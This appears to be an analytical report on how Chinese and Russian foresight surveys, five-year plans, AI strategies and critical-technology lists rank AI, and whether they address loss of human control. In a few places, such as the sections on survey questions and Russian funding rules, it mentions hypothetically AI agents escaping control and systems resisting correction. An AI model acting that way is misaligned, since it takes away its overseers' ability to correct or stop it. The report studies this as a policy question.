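# How Chinese and Russian State Foresight and Planning Describe AI's Priorities and Risks

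## What these documents are and how to read them

China and Russia steer technology through published state documents. Officials survey experts about the technologies that will matter over the next 10 to 30 years, list technologies to favour or protect, and write strategies and multi-year plans that direct money and people toward them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the main subjects of this planning. Whether the documents treat AI only as something to build and use, or also as something that could escape human control, matters for international agreements. A line in a national plan can change a budget or how superiors judge a ministry's work, whereas a minister can voice concern about AI at a summit without anything changing at home.

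Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A criminal who writes malware with a chatbot has not lost control of it, because the chatbot is doing what the criminal wants. A factory whose camera system misreads labels has not lost control either, because an engineer can switch the system off. Planners in both states worry about losing access to foreign chips, but a country that loses access has lost control of its supply, while its AI systems still do what their operators want.

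### China: from Party recommendations to standards

The Five-Year Plan is China's main national planning document. China has carried out 14 since 1953, and on 12 March 2026 its legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), approved the 15th, for 2026 to 2030. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the NPC adopted a law on how such plans are made, which largely codifies existing practice.

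*Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) presents the adopted law alongside its three earlier drafts. The law sets out the steps for making a plan. First, the Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, and the State Council, China's cabinet, organises the drafting based on them (article 7). The State Council must put major questions to panels of experts, who write a report (article 13), and it draws on universities, research institutes, think tanks and industry associations (article 14). Expert foresight can enter the plan at this stage. The draft then goes to the Party leadership and on to the National People's Congress (NPC), where a committee reviews it before the full vote. After the plan is published, the State Council must propose any change, the Party leadership must consent and the NPC's Standing Committee must approve it (article 21).

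The recommendations are a Party document, not a statute, but the law requires the draft plan to start from them. The plan refers to them in its opening paragraph (English version in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

The plan binds state bodies most. National plans for particular sectors, regions and land use must agree with it on main goals, major projects and risk prevention (article 24). Central government money goes first to the tasks, policies and projects that the plan lists (article 27). Legislators also wanted fiscal, monetary, industrial and other policies to align with the plan, and they added science and technology policy to that group only in the final text (article 25). Zhou Guangquan, deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, argues that the law turns the Party's proposals into binding state will. China Policy's *Two Sessions* reports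 Zhou's view that the law also sets up a rigid hierarchy over local and sectoral plans.

Enforcement is weaker than that description suggests. Superiors are to use a department's record in carrying out the plan as "an important reference" when they assess the department (article 34). Officials face legal liability for abuse of power, neglect of duty, favouritism and other unlawful acts (article 35), but the article does not list missing a target among them. The plan is also meant to "guide and regulate" the conduct of companies and private persons (article 4), but the law contains no penalty for a firm that ignores it.

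Some parts of the plan are also more binding than others. Of its 20 headline indicators, 8 are binding and 12 are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects the result but does not guarantee it. Chapter 62 requires officials to divide up and assign responsibility for the binding indicators. For indicators on industrial development, the state commits only to creating favourable conditions. None of the 20 indicators measures AI. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which is anticipatory.

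Ministry and provincial plans sit below the national plan, as do government programmes such as the AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. These programmes can predate the national plan. The AI+ initiative dates from August 2025, seven months before the plan that now calls for its full implementation.

The government needs laws or regulations to bind companies and the public. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) lists the central agencies that can issue binding "departmental rules": the ministries and commissions, the central bank, the National Audit Office, and regulators directly under the State Council. A bill that year extended this power to other bodies designated by national law, such as the State Cryptography Administration.

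Technical standards are at the bottom of the chain, but even their drafting follows central guidelines, which the government last issued in 2024. The guidelines cover standards "whether safety-related or not", according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Standards still matter, because an engineer at a Chinese AI company may never need to read the Five-Year Plan but will have to know what the standards require of training data.

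### Russia: from decree to budget

In Russia, the president's signature gives a strategy much of the authority that plans in China get from the Party and the legislature. The president approves the strategy by decree and orders the government to carry it out. The legal basis is the constitution, the 2014 federal law on strategic planning (No. 172-FZ) and earlier decrees.

The Kremlin's *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) shows the mechanism in one document. A one-page decree approves the strategy and orders the government to create a federal project on AI, report to the president every year, and include money for the decree in every draft budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy is the basis for federal and regional programmes and for the planning documents of state corporations and companies in which the state holds shares (point 3). Officials need only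 take it "into account" for a second group, which includes the country's national projects (point 4). The strategy directs private firms less closely, through an association to coordinate business and scientific organisations (point 54).

The strategy leaves much of the detail to later documents. It called for a "significant increase" in Russian AI articles and their citations by 2024 (point 33) but gave no number. The government had to set the target values, and the method for calculating them, in a separate action plan (point 56). The strategy also calls for an amendment every three years (point 59), but the president revised it only in 2024, after the first deadline had passed.

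Several strategies of this kind can apply to AI at once. The Kremlin's *On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (2021) is a "basic strategic planning document", cites the same law of 2014, and defines the national interests that state policy must protect. Science has its own strategy, and the Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research institute, traced the decrees and programmes that followed the current one during 2024. The president approved the strategy in February. A decree on national goals followed in May, and one listing priority technologies in June. By the end of the year the government had formed eight national projects, which are large state programmes with their own targets, to develop the chosen fields.

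National projects turn broad aims into numerical targets. The guiding idea of the 2024 science strategy is technological sovereignty, a state's ability to make and run key technologies without foreign permission or supply. In the project for nuclear and energy technologies, the government put the current level of sovereignty at 72% and set a goal of 90% by 2030. Risks do not automatically become targets in this way, because someone has to decide that the danger needs a project, choose a measure for it and fund the work.

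### Words that do not translate cleanly

English separates safety, which usually concerns accidents and harmful behaviour, from security, which usually concerns attackers and enemies. Chinese uses *anquan* for both and Russian uses *bezopasnost*, so the translator chooses which word appears in English. One English translation of Russia's 2021 security strategy calls the same law, No. 390-FZ, "On Safety" in the decree and "On Security" two pages later. DigiChina's *Translation* of a Chinese white paper on AI has a heading about "security management" and, just below it, a call for "safety management" laws. In the English version of China's Five-Year Plan, the chapter on AI governance goes from a "safety regulatory framework" to "security assessment" within two sentences.

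The term *anquan* can cover things that an English-speaking AI researcher would not usually group together. One Chinese standard for generative AI, which CSET translated as a safety standard, lists more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms and leaks of personal data. It also has guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and a clause on supply chain security for the hardware the models run on.

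Observers disagree about how far the use of *anquan* in Chinese documents reflects concerns shared abroad. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, has argued that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further and wrote that China cares about the same safety risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against imagining agreement, and gives as an example the AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Because the word is so broad, a promise of *anquan* may cover loss of control without mentioning it, or may have nothing to do with it, and readers can tell only from the surrounding sentences.

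"Controllable" is even easier to misread, because it seems to refer to human control of AI. In the Five-Year Plan's call for an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, it means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. The plan also uses both adjectives for a cross-border payment system for China's currency, where the concern is not a system developing its own aims. An official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* spoke instead of "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI development, where the word more likely means human control. The neighbouring adjective is usually the best clue, since "independent" suggests a concern with supply and "trustworthy" a concern with behaviour. Some uses remain ambiguous, such as the "controllable ecology" that the white paper lists among its methods of managing AI.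 "Control" can also be administrative, as in the plan's framework for "risk prevention and control", which describes what officials do about hazards of any kind.

The last doubtful term is "general AI". The plan refers to exploring pathways towards it, but the Chinese adjective, *tongyong*, also means "general-purpose", which is how the translators describe large language models in the next sentence. So the phrase may refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like breadth, or only to a system with many uses. Russia's 2019 strategy is clearer, since it defines "strong" AI as able, like a person, to solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. That definition also describes breadth, but it sets no level of performance, as many English definitions of AGI do.

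### Five questions for every sentence about AI

Vague hopes and funded orders sound much the same in official documents. To tell them apart, it helps to ask which risk a sentence names, who must act, by when, with what money, and which indicator will be used to judge the result.

Here are two sentences invented for illustration. The priority sentence is "By 2030 the industry ministry will raise the share of large factories using domestic AI models to 60%, with funds from the central budget." The risk sentence is "We will strengthen research on the risks of advanced AI and ensure that it remains safe and controllable."

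| Question | Invented priority sentence | Invented risk sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | None directly; "domestic" hints at dependence on foreign suppliers | "The risks of advanced AI", none singled out |
| Who must act? | The industry ministry | "We" |
| By when? | 2030 | No date |
| With what money? | The central budget | No source |
| Against what indicator? | 60% of large factories | None |

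An official could fail only at the first task, and an auditor could prove it. The second sentence also doesn't establish that its drafters had loss of control in mind, because "controllable" could refer to suppliers and "research" could concern fraud.

Real sentences seldom divide so neatly. Chinese plans consist largely of "we will" sentences, even for industrial aims, and the line about general AI has no ministry, date or sum either. Readers therefore need to compare a vague sentence about risk with the sentences about priorities around it. If both are vague, the vagueness comes from the type of document, but if the plan sets a numerical target for factories and makes only a general promise to address a risk, the difference reflects a choice.

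Lower-level documents also help show how much force a statement has. Chapter 62 of the Chinese plan requires regions and departments to write detailed arrangements that their superiors can assess, and Russia's strategy leaves its target values to the government's action plan. A weakly worded sentence in either document can gain force from a later rule, standard or budget line. If none follows after several years, the sentence probably never had much force.

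### What silence can show

Omissions from a plan have consequences, whatever the drafters privately believe. In China, a task left out of the national plan does not get priority for central funds under article 27. Omissions are most informative where the drafters are otherwise specific. The Chinese plan's chapter on AI governance promises action against data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, so the drafters' general preference for vague language cannot explain why another danger is missing from that list.

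If one level of documents doesn't mention a topic, however, that is poor evidence that the whole state ignores it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found a growing concern with loss of control in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. Someone who searched only the top-level documents could miss that concern. Some material is also never published, and article 13 of the planning law requires experts who advise on a plan to keep any state secrets they learn while doing so.

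What a reader can infer from an omission also depends on the document's date. Russia's original AI strategy appeared in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so its omissions about today's AI agents are weak evidence of what Russian officials think of them now. Timing is a less plausible explanation for an omission in the 2024 amendment or in a plan from 2026.

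## How foresight surveys pick technologies, and what they say about AI

Technology foresight refers to the expert surveys and related studies that feed into state planning. The usual method is the Delphi survey. Organisers send a questionnaire to a large group of experts, who answer anonymously, and then send it again with the group's results so that each expert can keep or change their answers. The aim is to reach agreement without the most forceful speakers dominating, as they might in a meeting. Japan has run such surveys about every five years since 1971, and Chinese organisers modelled theirs on them, as 辻野 and 横尾 (2006) explained in *中国における技術予測*, a review for Japan's science policy institute.

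Three Chinese bodies run national foresight exercises. The Ministry of Science and Technology began its survey in 2002 and repeats it every five years to prepare its science planning. In the first survey, which the ministry timed to inform the 11th Five-Year Plan, 929 experts rated 483 technologies in six fields. *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2004) describes the opening stage, in which the organisers invited more than 1,300 experts to judge 222 technologies, and reports a second-round response rate of 46.8%.

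The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, followed in 2003 with a survey on 409 technologies, which 975 experts answered. *Technology foresight towards 2020 in China* (Mu, Ren and colleagues, 2008) introduced the survey to foreign readers and noted that foresight influences national decisions more in some countries than in others. The Chinese Academy of Engineering came last. In 2015 and 2016, it studied the period to 2035 with the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research. The two began a study of the period to 2040 in 2021.

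### From patent scans to a list for planners

The organisers of the 2040 study began by checking their previous work. *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (周, 张 and colleagues, 2024), an account of the study's methods, reports that field experts would have dropped about 17% of the technologies on the 2035 list and changed another 20%. The team then scanned patents and research papers with purpose-built software, which also proposes candidate technologies. Meanwhile, they described the economy and society China could have by 2040 and worked out what engineering these would need. Experts narrowed all these suggestions to a first list of 897 candidates in 11 fields.

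To find experts to rate the technologies, the organisers used the database from the 2035 study, nominations from the academy and the foundation, recommendations from other experts, and online volunteers. In the first round they invited 7,025 experts, and 2,362 answered. They used the comments to add, cut and reword entries, which brought the list to 922 technologies. For the second round they invited 9,839 experts, and the 2,925 who took part saw the first-round results next to the questions. This round produced 26,907 completed forms, or about 29 for each technology.

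Those numbers are respectable for a survey this wide, but fewer than a third of the invited experts took part in the second round. Anonymity also doesn't solve the problem that the people who know a technology best often work on it and have an interest in seeing it ranked highly.

After the second round, organisers check whether opinions have converged, usually by seeing whether the answers are closer together than in the first round. *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* (Yuan, 2025), a set of slides by a researcher at the science ministry's institute, includes a "consensus test" at this point but gives no threshold for passing it.

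In the 2040 study, expert panels made the final choice after discussing the survey results over several more rounds. They chose 110 core technologies, on which a particular field depends; 25 common technologies, which are useful across many fields; and 21 disruptive technologies, which could overturn one or more fields within 20 years. About one in six candidates made the final lists.

The academy's strategists then connect the chosen technologies to national needs, research tasks and proposed major projects. At the ministry, according to Yuan, planners receive a list of key technologies and recommendations for major projects, while published reports are meant to guide investors and local governments. All of this is advice that gains force only if planners copy it into a document such as the Five-Year Plan. In its first survey the ministry asked about national security but left the answers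 out of the published reports, and it put its final selection of "national key technologies" into an internal document.

### How the importance index works

Organisers turn the experts' ticks into a ranking in two steps. In the first, they average the answers to a question and give more weight to experts who know the technology well:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here r is an expert's rating and w is the weight for that expert's familiarity with the subject. Both academies weight answers this way. The weights and ratings below are invented.

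Suppose three experts rate the economic importance of AI agents that manage power grids. The first builds such agents, has a weight of 4 and gives a rating of 100. The second knows the subject fairly well, has a weight of 2 and gives 75. The third comes from a neighbouring field, has a weight of 1 and gives 25. The weighted score is (400 + 150 + 25) ÷ 7, or about 82. A simple average would be about 67, and most of the difference comes from the third expert's low weight.

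In the second step, organisers combine scores for different kinds of importance. The Academy of Engineering used three composite indices for its 2040 study, one per list. Each joins the importance of a technology's applications, both economic and for society and national security, to a quality of the technology itself: how central it is to its field, how widely useful, or how disruptive. The Academy of Sciences combined three scores, for economic growth (E), quality of life (L) and national security (S), by taking the root of the sum of their squares:

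importance = √(E² + L² + S²)

If the grid agents score 80, 60 and 0, their importance is √(6,400 + 3,600), or 100. A technology that scores 47, 47 and 46 has the same total of 140 but an importance of only 81. Squaring favours a technology that is outstanding for one purpose over one that is moderately useful for all three.

Neither step deducts points for danger. If the third expert gave a low rating out of fear that operators could not stop a malfunctioning agent, the form would record the same number as for an expert who thought the agents would never sell. Fear can even raise a technology's ranking, because someone who believes that AI could threaten the state has good reason to rate it very important for national security.

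Organisers can also select by rank. In the information and electronics part of the 2035 study, *中国工程科技信息与电子领域2035技术预见研究* (安, 李 and colleagues, 2017) required a critical technology to rank in the top five for both its own importance and the importance of its uses. The rule was meant to make selection stricter, and only three of 39 technologies met it.

### Where AI ranked, and when experts expected it

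AI was a minor subject in the first surveys. The ministry's experts chose 26 of their 100 most important technologies from information and communications, and 辻野 and 横尾 list examples including information security, supercomputers and software for processing Chinese text. The Academy of Sciences had a subfield for AI and human–machine technology. In 2005 it also published an expert's essay on "brain-like artificial intelligence", one of 44 topics it presented as especially important. The topic was not in the Academy's survey, so it has no rank or predicted date.

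The three technologies that passed the double top-five test in the 2035 study were big data, advanced computing, and a network linking satellites with ground systems. AI was not named among them, although modern AI needs the first two.

| Technology | Importance of the technology itself | Importance of its uses | Expected in China, first round | Expected in China, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
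| Big data | 93.95 | 94.56 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Advanced computing | 91.07 | 92.44 | 2031 | 2026 |

The two rounds were less than a year apart, yet the experts moved the date for advanced computing by five years. Big data rose from 21st place to first for the importance of the technology itself. A Delphi survey is supposed to make opinions converge, but changes this large suggest that something besides the survey process affected the answers. 安 and colleagues point out that the second round fell at the start of the 13th Five-Year Plan, when each field was holding intensive discussions to unify its thinking. They also connect a higher rating for China's research on the satellite network to the government's new emphasis on internet power and to its major science projects. So while surveys inform plans, experts who have just read a plan also tend to adjust their answers to it.

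By the 2040 study, AI had become its own heading. One of the four groups of common technologies covers "new-generation information and artificial intelligence". It includes sixth-generation mobile networks with built-in AI, brain–computer interfaces, and perception and "intelligent cognition" in complex scenes, which 周 and colleagues expect to be widely used in autonomous unmanned systems. Intelligent manufacturing appears in another group, and AI with brain simulation appears under health. The list of disruptive technologies has a group for quantum technology and AI. The panels chose two entries for this group: brain science and brain-inspired computing, which they hope will yield "super brain" chips and brain-like robots, and virtual twins of the human body for medicine. Robots that imitate living things are on the same list, under manufacturing.

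The study's account gives timing results only for the whole list, so they don't show when experts expected any single AI technology. Experts expected more than half of the candidates to exist somewhere in the world before 2028. They expected China to get them generally up to four years later, but to be level or ahead on 59. They rated China equal to the international level on more than half of the list, but information and electronics was one of the fields with a large share of weak spots.

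The Chinese Academy of Engineering released a shorter-range list in the summer of 2025. China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) reported that the list named nearly 300 technologies in information engineering and AI that the academy expected to become hotspots within five to ten years. The shorter horizon makes sense because forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. The academy's team compared two successive Japanese surveys and found that about 61% of the technologies in the information field had changed between them, compared with about 45% overall.

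However, several important predictions in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' information technology roadmap to 2050 have held up, according to 洪 (2025), who compared the roadmap with developments over the past 15 years in *人工智能驱动信息技术体系重构与再造*. 洪 works at one of the academy's institutes and so is not a disinterested judge. 洪 also expects the rapid evolution of AI to drive the rebuilding of information technology over the next decade.

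### What the organisers ask about harm

Yuan works at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), which works for the science ministry. The slides, from November 2025, list 14 headings for a Delphi questionnaire. Under four of them, experts are to judge a technology's importance, China's distance from the leading countries, China's current research ability and the best path of development. Five more cover the technology's effects on high-tech industry, traditional industry, the environment and resource use, quality of life, and international competitiveness. The other five cover commercial prospects, intellectual property, the expected date, recommended measures and free comments. No heading covers accidents, misuse or loss of control.

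These slides are from one researcher's talk, and the ministry may send out a different form. But they closely resemble what the ministry is known to have used. Its first survey had 17 questions, five of them about effects, and three of those five covered new industries, existing industries and competitiveness, as the slides do. Yang and colleagues also calculated separate indices for importance, high-tech industry and traditional industry. Yuan was therefore likely showing a template that the ministry's foresight staff have used for two decades, though it could be an old one that no longer matches the current questionnaire.

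The published descriptions of four questionnaires, set side by side, show how little room there was for an expert to report a danger.

| Exercise | Main things experts judged | Where a danger could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry, from 2002 | Importance, effects, China's level, cost, date, government measures | National security question, with answers unpublished |
| Academy of Sciences, from 2003 | Importance, date, feasibility, leading countries, constraints | Laws, policies and standards, as one of six constraints |
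| CASTED slides, 2025 | Importance, gap with leaders, five effects, commercial prospects, date | Environmental effects and free comments |
| Academy of Engineering, to 2040 | Importance, disruptiveness, China's level, leading countries, date, constraints | "Harm or ethical risk", as one of ten constraints |

The Academy of Sciences' report gave four arguments for doing foresight, the last of which was that it can warn of the harm a future technology may do to society and the environment. But none of the subjects that 辻野 and 横尾 list for the Academy's questionnaire would have collected such warnings. By contrast, Yuan's slides say that one benefit of foresight is to "reduce resistance to technological development".

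The 2040 study is the best available test of whether a survey built to find opportunities can also identify risks, because it included a question about them. Its organisers added "harm or ethical risk" to the list of factors that might hold a technology back, explaining that some frontier technologies carry risks and ethical limits. They also added the need for a scientific breakthrough, foreign restrictions, and economic viability.

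周 and colleagues report that research funding, skilled people and the industrial base held technologies back most in every field, and that standards, coordination and the need for scientific breakthroughs were also widespread constraints. They give no figure for harm or ethical risk. Perhaps few experts selected it, or perhaps many selected it for a handful of technologies, including AI, and the totals for whole fields hid this.

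Even a full set of figures would be hard to interpret, because the organisers asked about obstacles to progress, and how much a danger slows progress can be very different from how serious it is. An expert who believes that autonomous AI agents may escape human control, but that competition will keep every company building them, should leave the box for harm empty. Another expert might tick it despite thinking the danger exaggerated, because they expect public opposition to slow development anyway.

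These surveys do include some dangers, as needs that a technology could meet. Information security and network security were among the most important technologies in the ministry's first survey because engineers could offer products to counter the threat. The 2040 study has an entire field for public safety, which *公共安全领域工程科技未来20年发展战略研究* (陈, 黄 and colleagues, 2024) organises around natural disasters, accidents, resilient cities and emergency response.

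Opportunity surveys therefore tend to miss dangers that come from the candidate technologies themselves, but they can pick up a danger for which someone has proposed a remedy. An organiser who wanted expert opinion on loss of control could add an item such as "methods for stopping and correcting autonomous AI systems" to the candidate list without redesigning the questionnaire. The item would then get an importance score, an expected date and an estimate of how far China is behind. This makes drafting the candidate list, which happens before experts answer any questions, the most important stage for AI safety.

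### The 2049 report

On 6 December 2025 the Tengchong Scientists Forum, a conference in Yunnan province, released a report with much bolder language. The first of its ten visions for 2049 is that AI will pass the "technological singularity" and advance towards artificial superintelligence. The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, and many worries about loss of control start from this idea. Other visions include household robots, flying cars, commercial fusion power and an "Internet of Agents".

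CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, presented the report as the country's first comprehensive attempt to describe its long-term technological prospects. This is misleading. The ministry had surveyed experts about the long term 23 years earlier, and the Academy of Sciences already had a roadmap to 2050, a year further ahead than the report looks. The report is also not a government forecast. The participants CGTN names are the forum's own centre, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and research units of Huawei, Tencent, China Mobile and the State Power Investment Corporation. China Mobile and the State Power Investment Corporation are state-owned, but their research units do not set national policy.

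The method was also looser. The participants held discussions over a year, and CGTN mentions no survey, scores or response rates. Yang Yuliang, a member of the Academy of Sciences, called the report "the first knock on the door of the future" and said many of the visions were still at an early stage.

According to CGTN's summary, AI beyond the singularity would amplify human thinking, creativity and decision-making through links between brains and machines. The summary mentions no dangers from AI, which is to be expected in a news story about a set of hopeful visions. The report shows that prominent Chinese companies and a leading AI laboratory are willing to put their names to a forecast of superintelligence. But it assigns no tasks to ministries, so it is weak evidence of what the state plans to do.

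### Russia: a long forecast and a short session

Russia's national forecast of science and technology runs to 2030. The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, coordinated the expert work for the education and science ministry, and the prime minister approved the result in January 2014. The forecast covers seven fields and places AI under information and communication technologies. It predates large language models by several years, so it is limited as evidence of current thinking on AI.

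A more recent exercise, a "strategic foresight session" on 30 May 2024, dealt directly with fundamental AI research. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko chaired it at the government's coordination centre. IIS's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024) relays the government's account. IIS is a Russian institute for the development of the information society, and its chairman took part as a member of an expert council on AI research.

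The participants arrived at 11 areas of exploratory research. The account names five of them:

- machine learning architectures and algorithms
- computing and data for AI
- foundation and generative models
- interaction between people and AI
- applied research for science, education and social services

The account does not mention any risk from AI. The six unnamed areas could include safety. Research on how people and AI interact might cover how operators keep control of a system, or only how to make a chatbot easier to use. Chernyshenko described AI as a driver of industry and spoke of training scientists to adapt generative AI to companies' needs. The government also planned to select six research centres to do applied work commissioned by industrial partners.

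The session was much smaller than a Chinese Delphi survey, but it led directly to an order for the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences to draw up a schedule for amending the state programme for scientific and technological progress. The economic development ministry was to advise on method. The participants' choice of topics could therefore reach a funded programme in one step, whereas China's academies give their lists to planners, who may not use them. The president's list of priority technologies followed within weeks.

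Foresight specialists in the two countries are in contact. Yuan gave the CASTED talk at HSE's annual foresight conference, and the Academy of Engineering's team cites an article on South Korean priority-setting from *Форсайт*, HSE's journal. The exchange is mostly about method. Yuan counted 46 abstracts on foresight, 18 of which mentioned AI, mainly to discuss what it could do for foresight and how it would change the work. Yuan raises one danger in the slides, that even a forecasting algorithm's developers may be unable to explain its results. Yuan warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable when AI assists or replaces human decision-making.

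## Critical-technology lists and the place of AI in them

A foresight survey can identify more than a hundred promising technologies, too many for a government to prioritise them all. A critical-technology list is the official selection. Inclusion can make a field eligible for research funding, influence what state bodies buy, or lead officials to restrict exports and foreign investment. *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*, an article from the digital-policy project CADE, says the American list may influence export controls, investment screening and research funding.

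Critical-technology lists differ greatly in force, even within one country, depending on the orders that accompany them. When the US government updated its list in 2024, it cautioned that the document "should not be interpreted as a priority list" for policy or funding, according to *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), by contrast, tells agencies to dedicate part of their research to keeping the United States ahead in each area on its list.

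### Russia's list of June 2024

In Decree 529 of 18 June 2024, President Vladimir Putin approved seven priority directions for science and technology and a list of 28 "most important knowledge-intensive technologies". The directions are efficient energy, preventive and personalised medicine, resilient agriculture, secure handling of information, intelligent transport and telecommunications, the "sociocultural identity" and education of Russian society, and adaptation to climate change. AI is not a separate direction, although the transport direction includes autonomous vehicles.

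The decree divides the 28 technologies into 21 critical and 7 cross-cutting ones. Susha, Gavrish and Kondratenko (2026) explain the difference in *Legal mechanisms and the evolution of lists of critical and cross-cutting technologies*. Critical technologies are needed for products that the economy, defence or state security depends on, and the state aims to be independent in them. Cross-cutting technologies serve many industries and can create or change markets, so the state treats them more as an investment.

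AI is item 25, in the cross-cutting group. The entry lists sectors of the economy, the social sphere "(including the sphere of public safety)" and government bodies as places to use "artificial intelligence technologies". The word *bezopasnost* (safety or security) appears only because public safety is one of those places. The entry doesn't mention testing, reliability or human control. It is broad enough for an agency to fund research on these subjects under it, but it gives no agency a reason to do so.

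Item 13 comes closer, though it doesn't mention AI. It covers "trusted and protected" system and application software, including software for managing social and economically significant systems. If a ministry used an AI model to run a power grid or a benefits system, the model's reliability could fall under this item. But "trusted" could also mean that the software contains no foreign back doors, which would fit a policy built on technological sovereignty.

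Russia's list classes forecasting as a critical technology, meaning one the state cannot do without. Item 16 covers systems analysis and forecasting of the country's socio-economic development and security "in the emerging world order". AI is grouped instead with technologies that change markets, although microelectronics, which AI needs, is in the critical group as item 11.

The previous list, which President Dmitry Medvedev approved in Decree 899 of July 2011, had 27 technologies and did not name AI. The nearest entries were "nano-, bio-, information, cognitive technologies" (item 8) and intelligent control systems for new kinds of transport (item 23). A 2015 amendment added robotic systems for military, special and dual use to the priority directions, not to the list of technologies. The 2006 list did not name AI either, and its closest entry was intelligent navigation and control systems.

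AI reached Russia's critical-technology list five years after the country adopted an AI strategy. Shashnov and Poznyak (2011) wrote in *S&T Priorities for Modernization of Russian Economy* that the government revised its lists every four years, but the next one came 13 years later. A list that changes this slowly records what officials have already decided to favour, and gives little evidence of their worries in a given year.

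### What an entry leads to in Russia

The decree gave the government three months to decide how much to spend on the listed technologies and how to speed up their development and use, according to a Bizon news report. Some of the money comes through the national projects that followed. The project on new materials and chemistry alone is supposed to recreate 55 critical technological chains, according to the Gaidar Institute's *The state of science and innovation*. Research grants also follow the list, and the Russian Science Foundation names Decree 529 among the decrees that its programme for 2025 to 2027 is meant to carry out.

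A law on technology policy, No. 523-FZ of December 2024, then made lists of critical and cross-cutting technologies a main instrument of that policy. The law's central device is the "technology cooperation map". A map for a medical AI system, for example, would specify the product, the listed technologies that go into it, the developer and suppliers, and a customer able to guarantee long-term demand. Participants receive more funding as they show that the technology, its production and its market have reached agreed levels of readiness.

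These levels measure how close a product is to use and sale. A system that kept malfunctioning would presumably not reach them, so the maps create some pressure to test. But Susha and colleagues describe no separate measure of safety, and a system that worked well in every trial could still be hard to stop once it was running a hospital's equipment.

As a cross-cutting technology, AI also qualifies for special support under a government resolution of July 2025. An organisation signs a development agreement with the government, the project needs at least 50% co-financing, and the government monitors it every quarter. These terms suit a large company that expects to sell something better than a laboratory studying how to correct AI systems that resist correction, which would have more trouble raising the co-financing.

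Another resolution, from August 2025, requires the state's financing bodies to score each project's risk from 0 to 1. A score up to 0.3 is low, up to 0.6 medium, up to 0.9 high, and anything above that critical. High-risk projects worth more than 5 billion roubles need approval from the presidium of a government commission. According to Susha and colleagues, the purpose is to reduce ineffective public spending, though AI safety researchers often ask for numerical thresholds of this kind.

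When the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law, it said the documents for each "national project of technological sovereignty" would set a deadline, the participants' obligations and their liability for failing to meet them. Participants still have a "right to justified risk", which presumably protects those who fail at something difficult. The law also sets special procurement rules for some companies with state participation that buy high-tech products under these projects. The projects are tied to critical technologies, so AI benefits mainly where it is part of such a technology.

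It is too early to know how well this system works. Susha and colleagues, who work at an institute in Minsk and recommend parts of the Russian model to Belarus, admit that the results of the cooperation maps still need a separate study. Business Magazine's *Putin* (2025) reported that the president called the pace of the new technology policy insufficient in December 2025. The older lists also had some practical use, since the 2006 list was the basis for the federal research programme of 2007 to 2012. But Medvedev's decree simply told the government to implement it, and Susha and colleagues argue that the lists of those years lacked a connected set of legal tools for turning a named technology into a product.

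### China's several lists

China has had no single equivalent of Decree 529, but it plans to create one. In EUCLERA's English version of the 15th Five-Year Plan, a sentence in chapter 8 commits the country to both foresight on frontier technologies and "a national list of critical and emerging technologies". For now, China uses several shorter lists, most of them in the plan itself.

One list in the plan names weak points where China depends on others or could be cut off: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in them. AI comes first on a separate list of strategic frontiers, ahead of quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, and is not on the list of weak points. Russian planning makes a similar division, also treating chips and software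 as vulnerabilities to remove and AI as a field to lead.

The plan expands the frontier list in a box with eight headings, from AI to deep space exploration. Under AI, it calls for high-performance chips, basic software and new model designs. It also calls for deeper research on "interpretability and decision-making" algorithms and stronger research on "AI data governance and security". Interpretability, the study of why an AI system produces a given output, is one of the main lines of AI safety research because engineers who can see how a system reaches a decision are more likely to notice when it is pursuing the wrong aim.

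The entry is therefore the nearest thing to an AI safety item in any of these Chinese and Russian lists, but it does not mention loss of control. Banks and hospitals want interpretable systems for ordinary reasons, such as explaining a refused loan or a diagnosis. The phrase about security could mean protecting data from theft or the safety of AI in general. A few lines later, the section on brain science calls for building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" and does not mention how people would keep it under control.

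The 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, also put AI first among its frontier fields. Its goals for AI were to develop basic theory, specialised chips and open-source platforms such as deep-learning frameworks, and to improve reasoning and the processing of images, speech and language.

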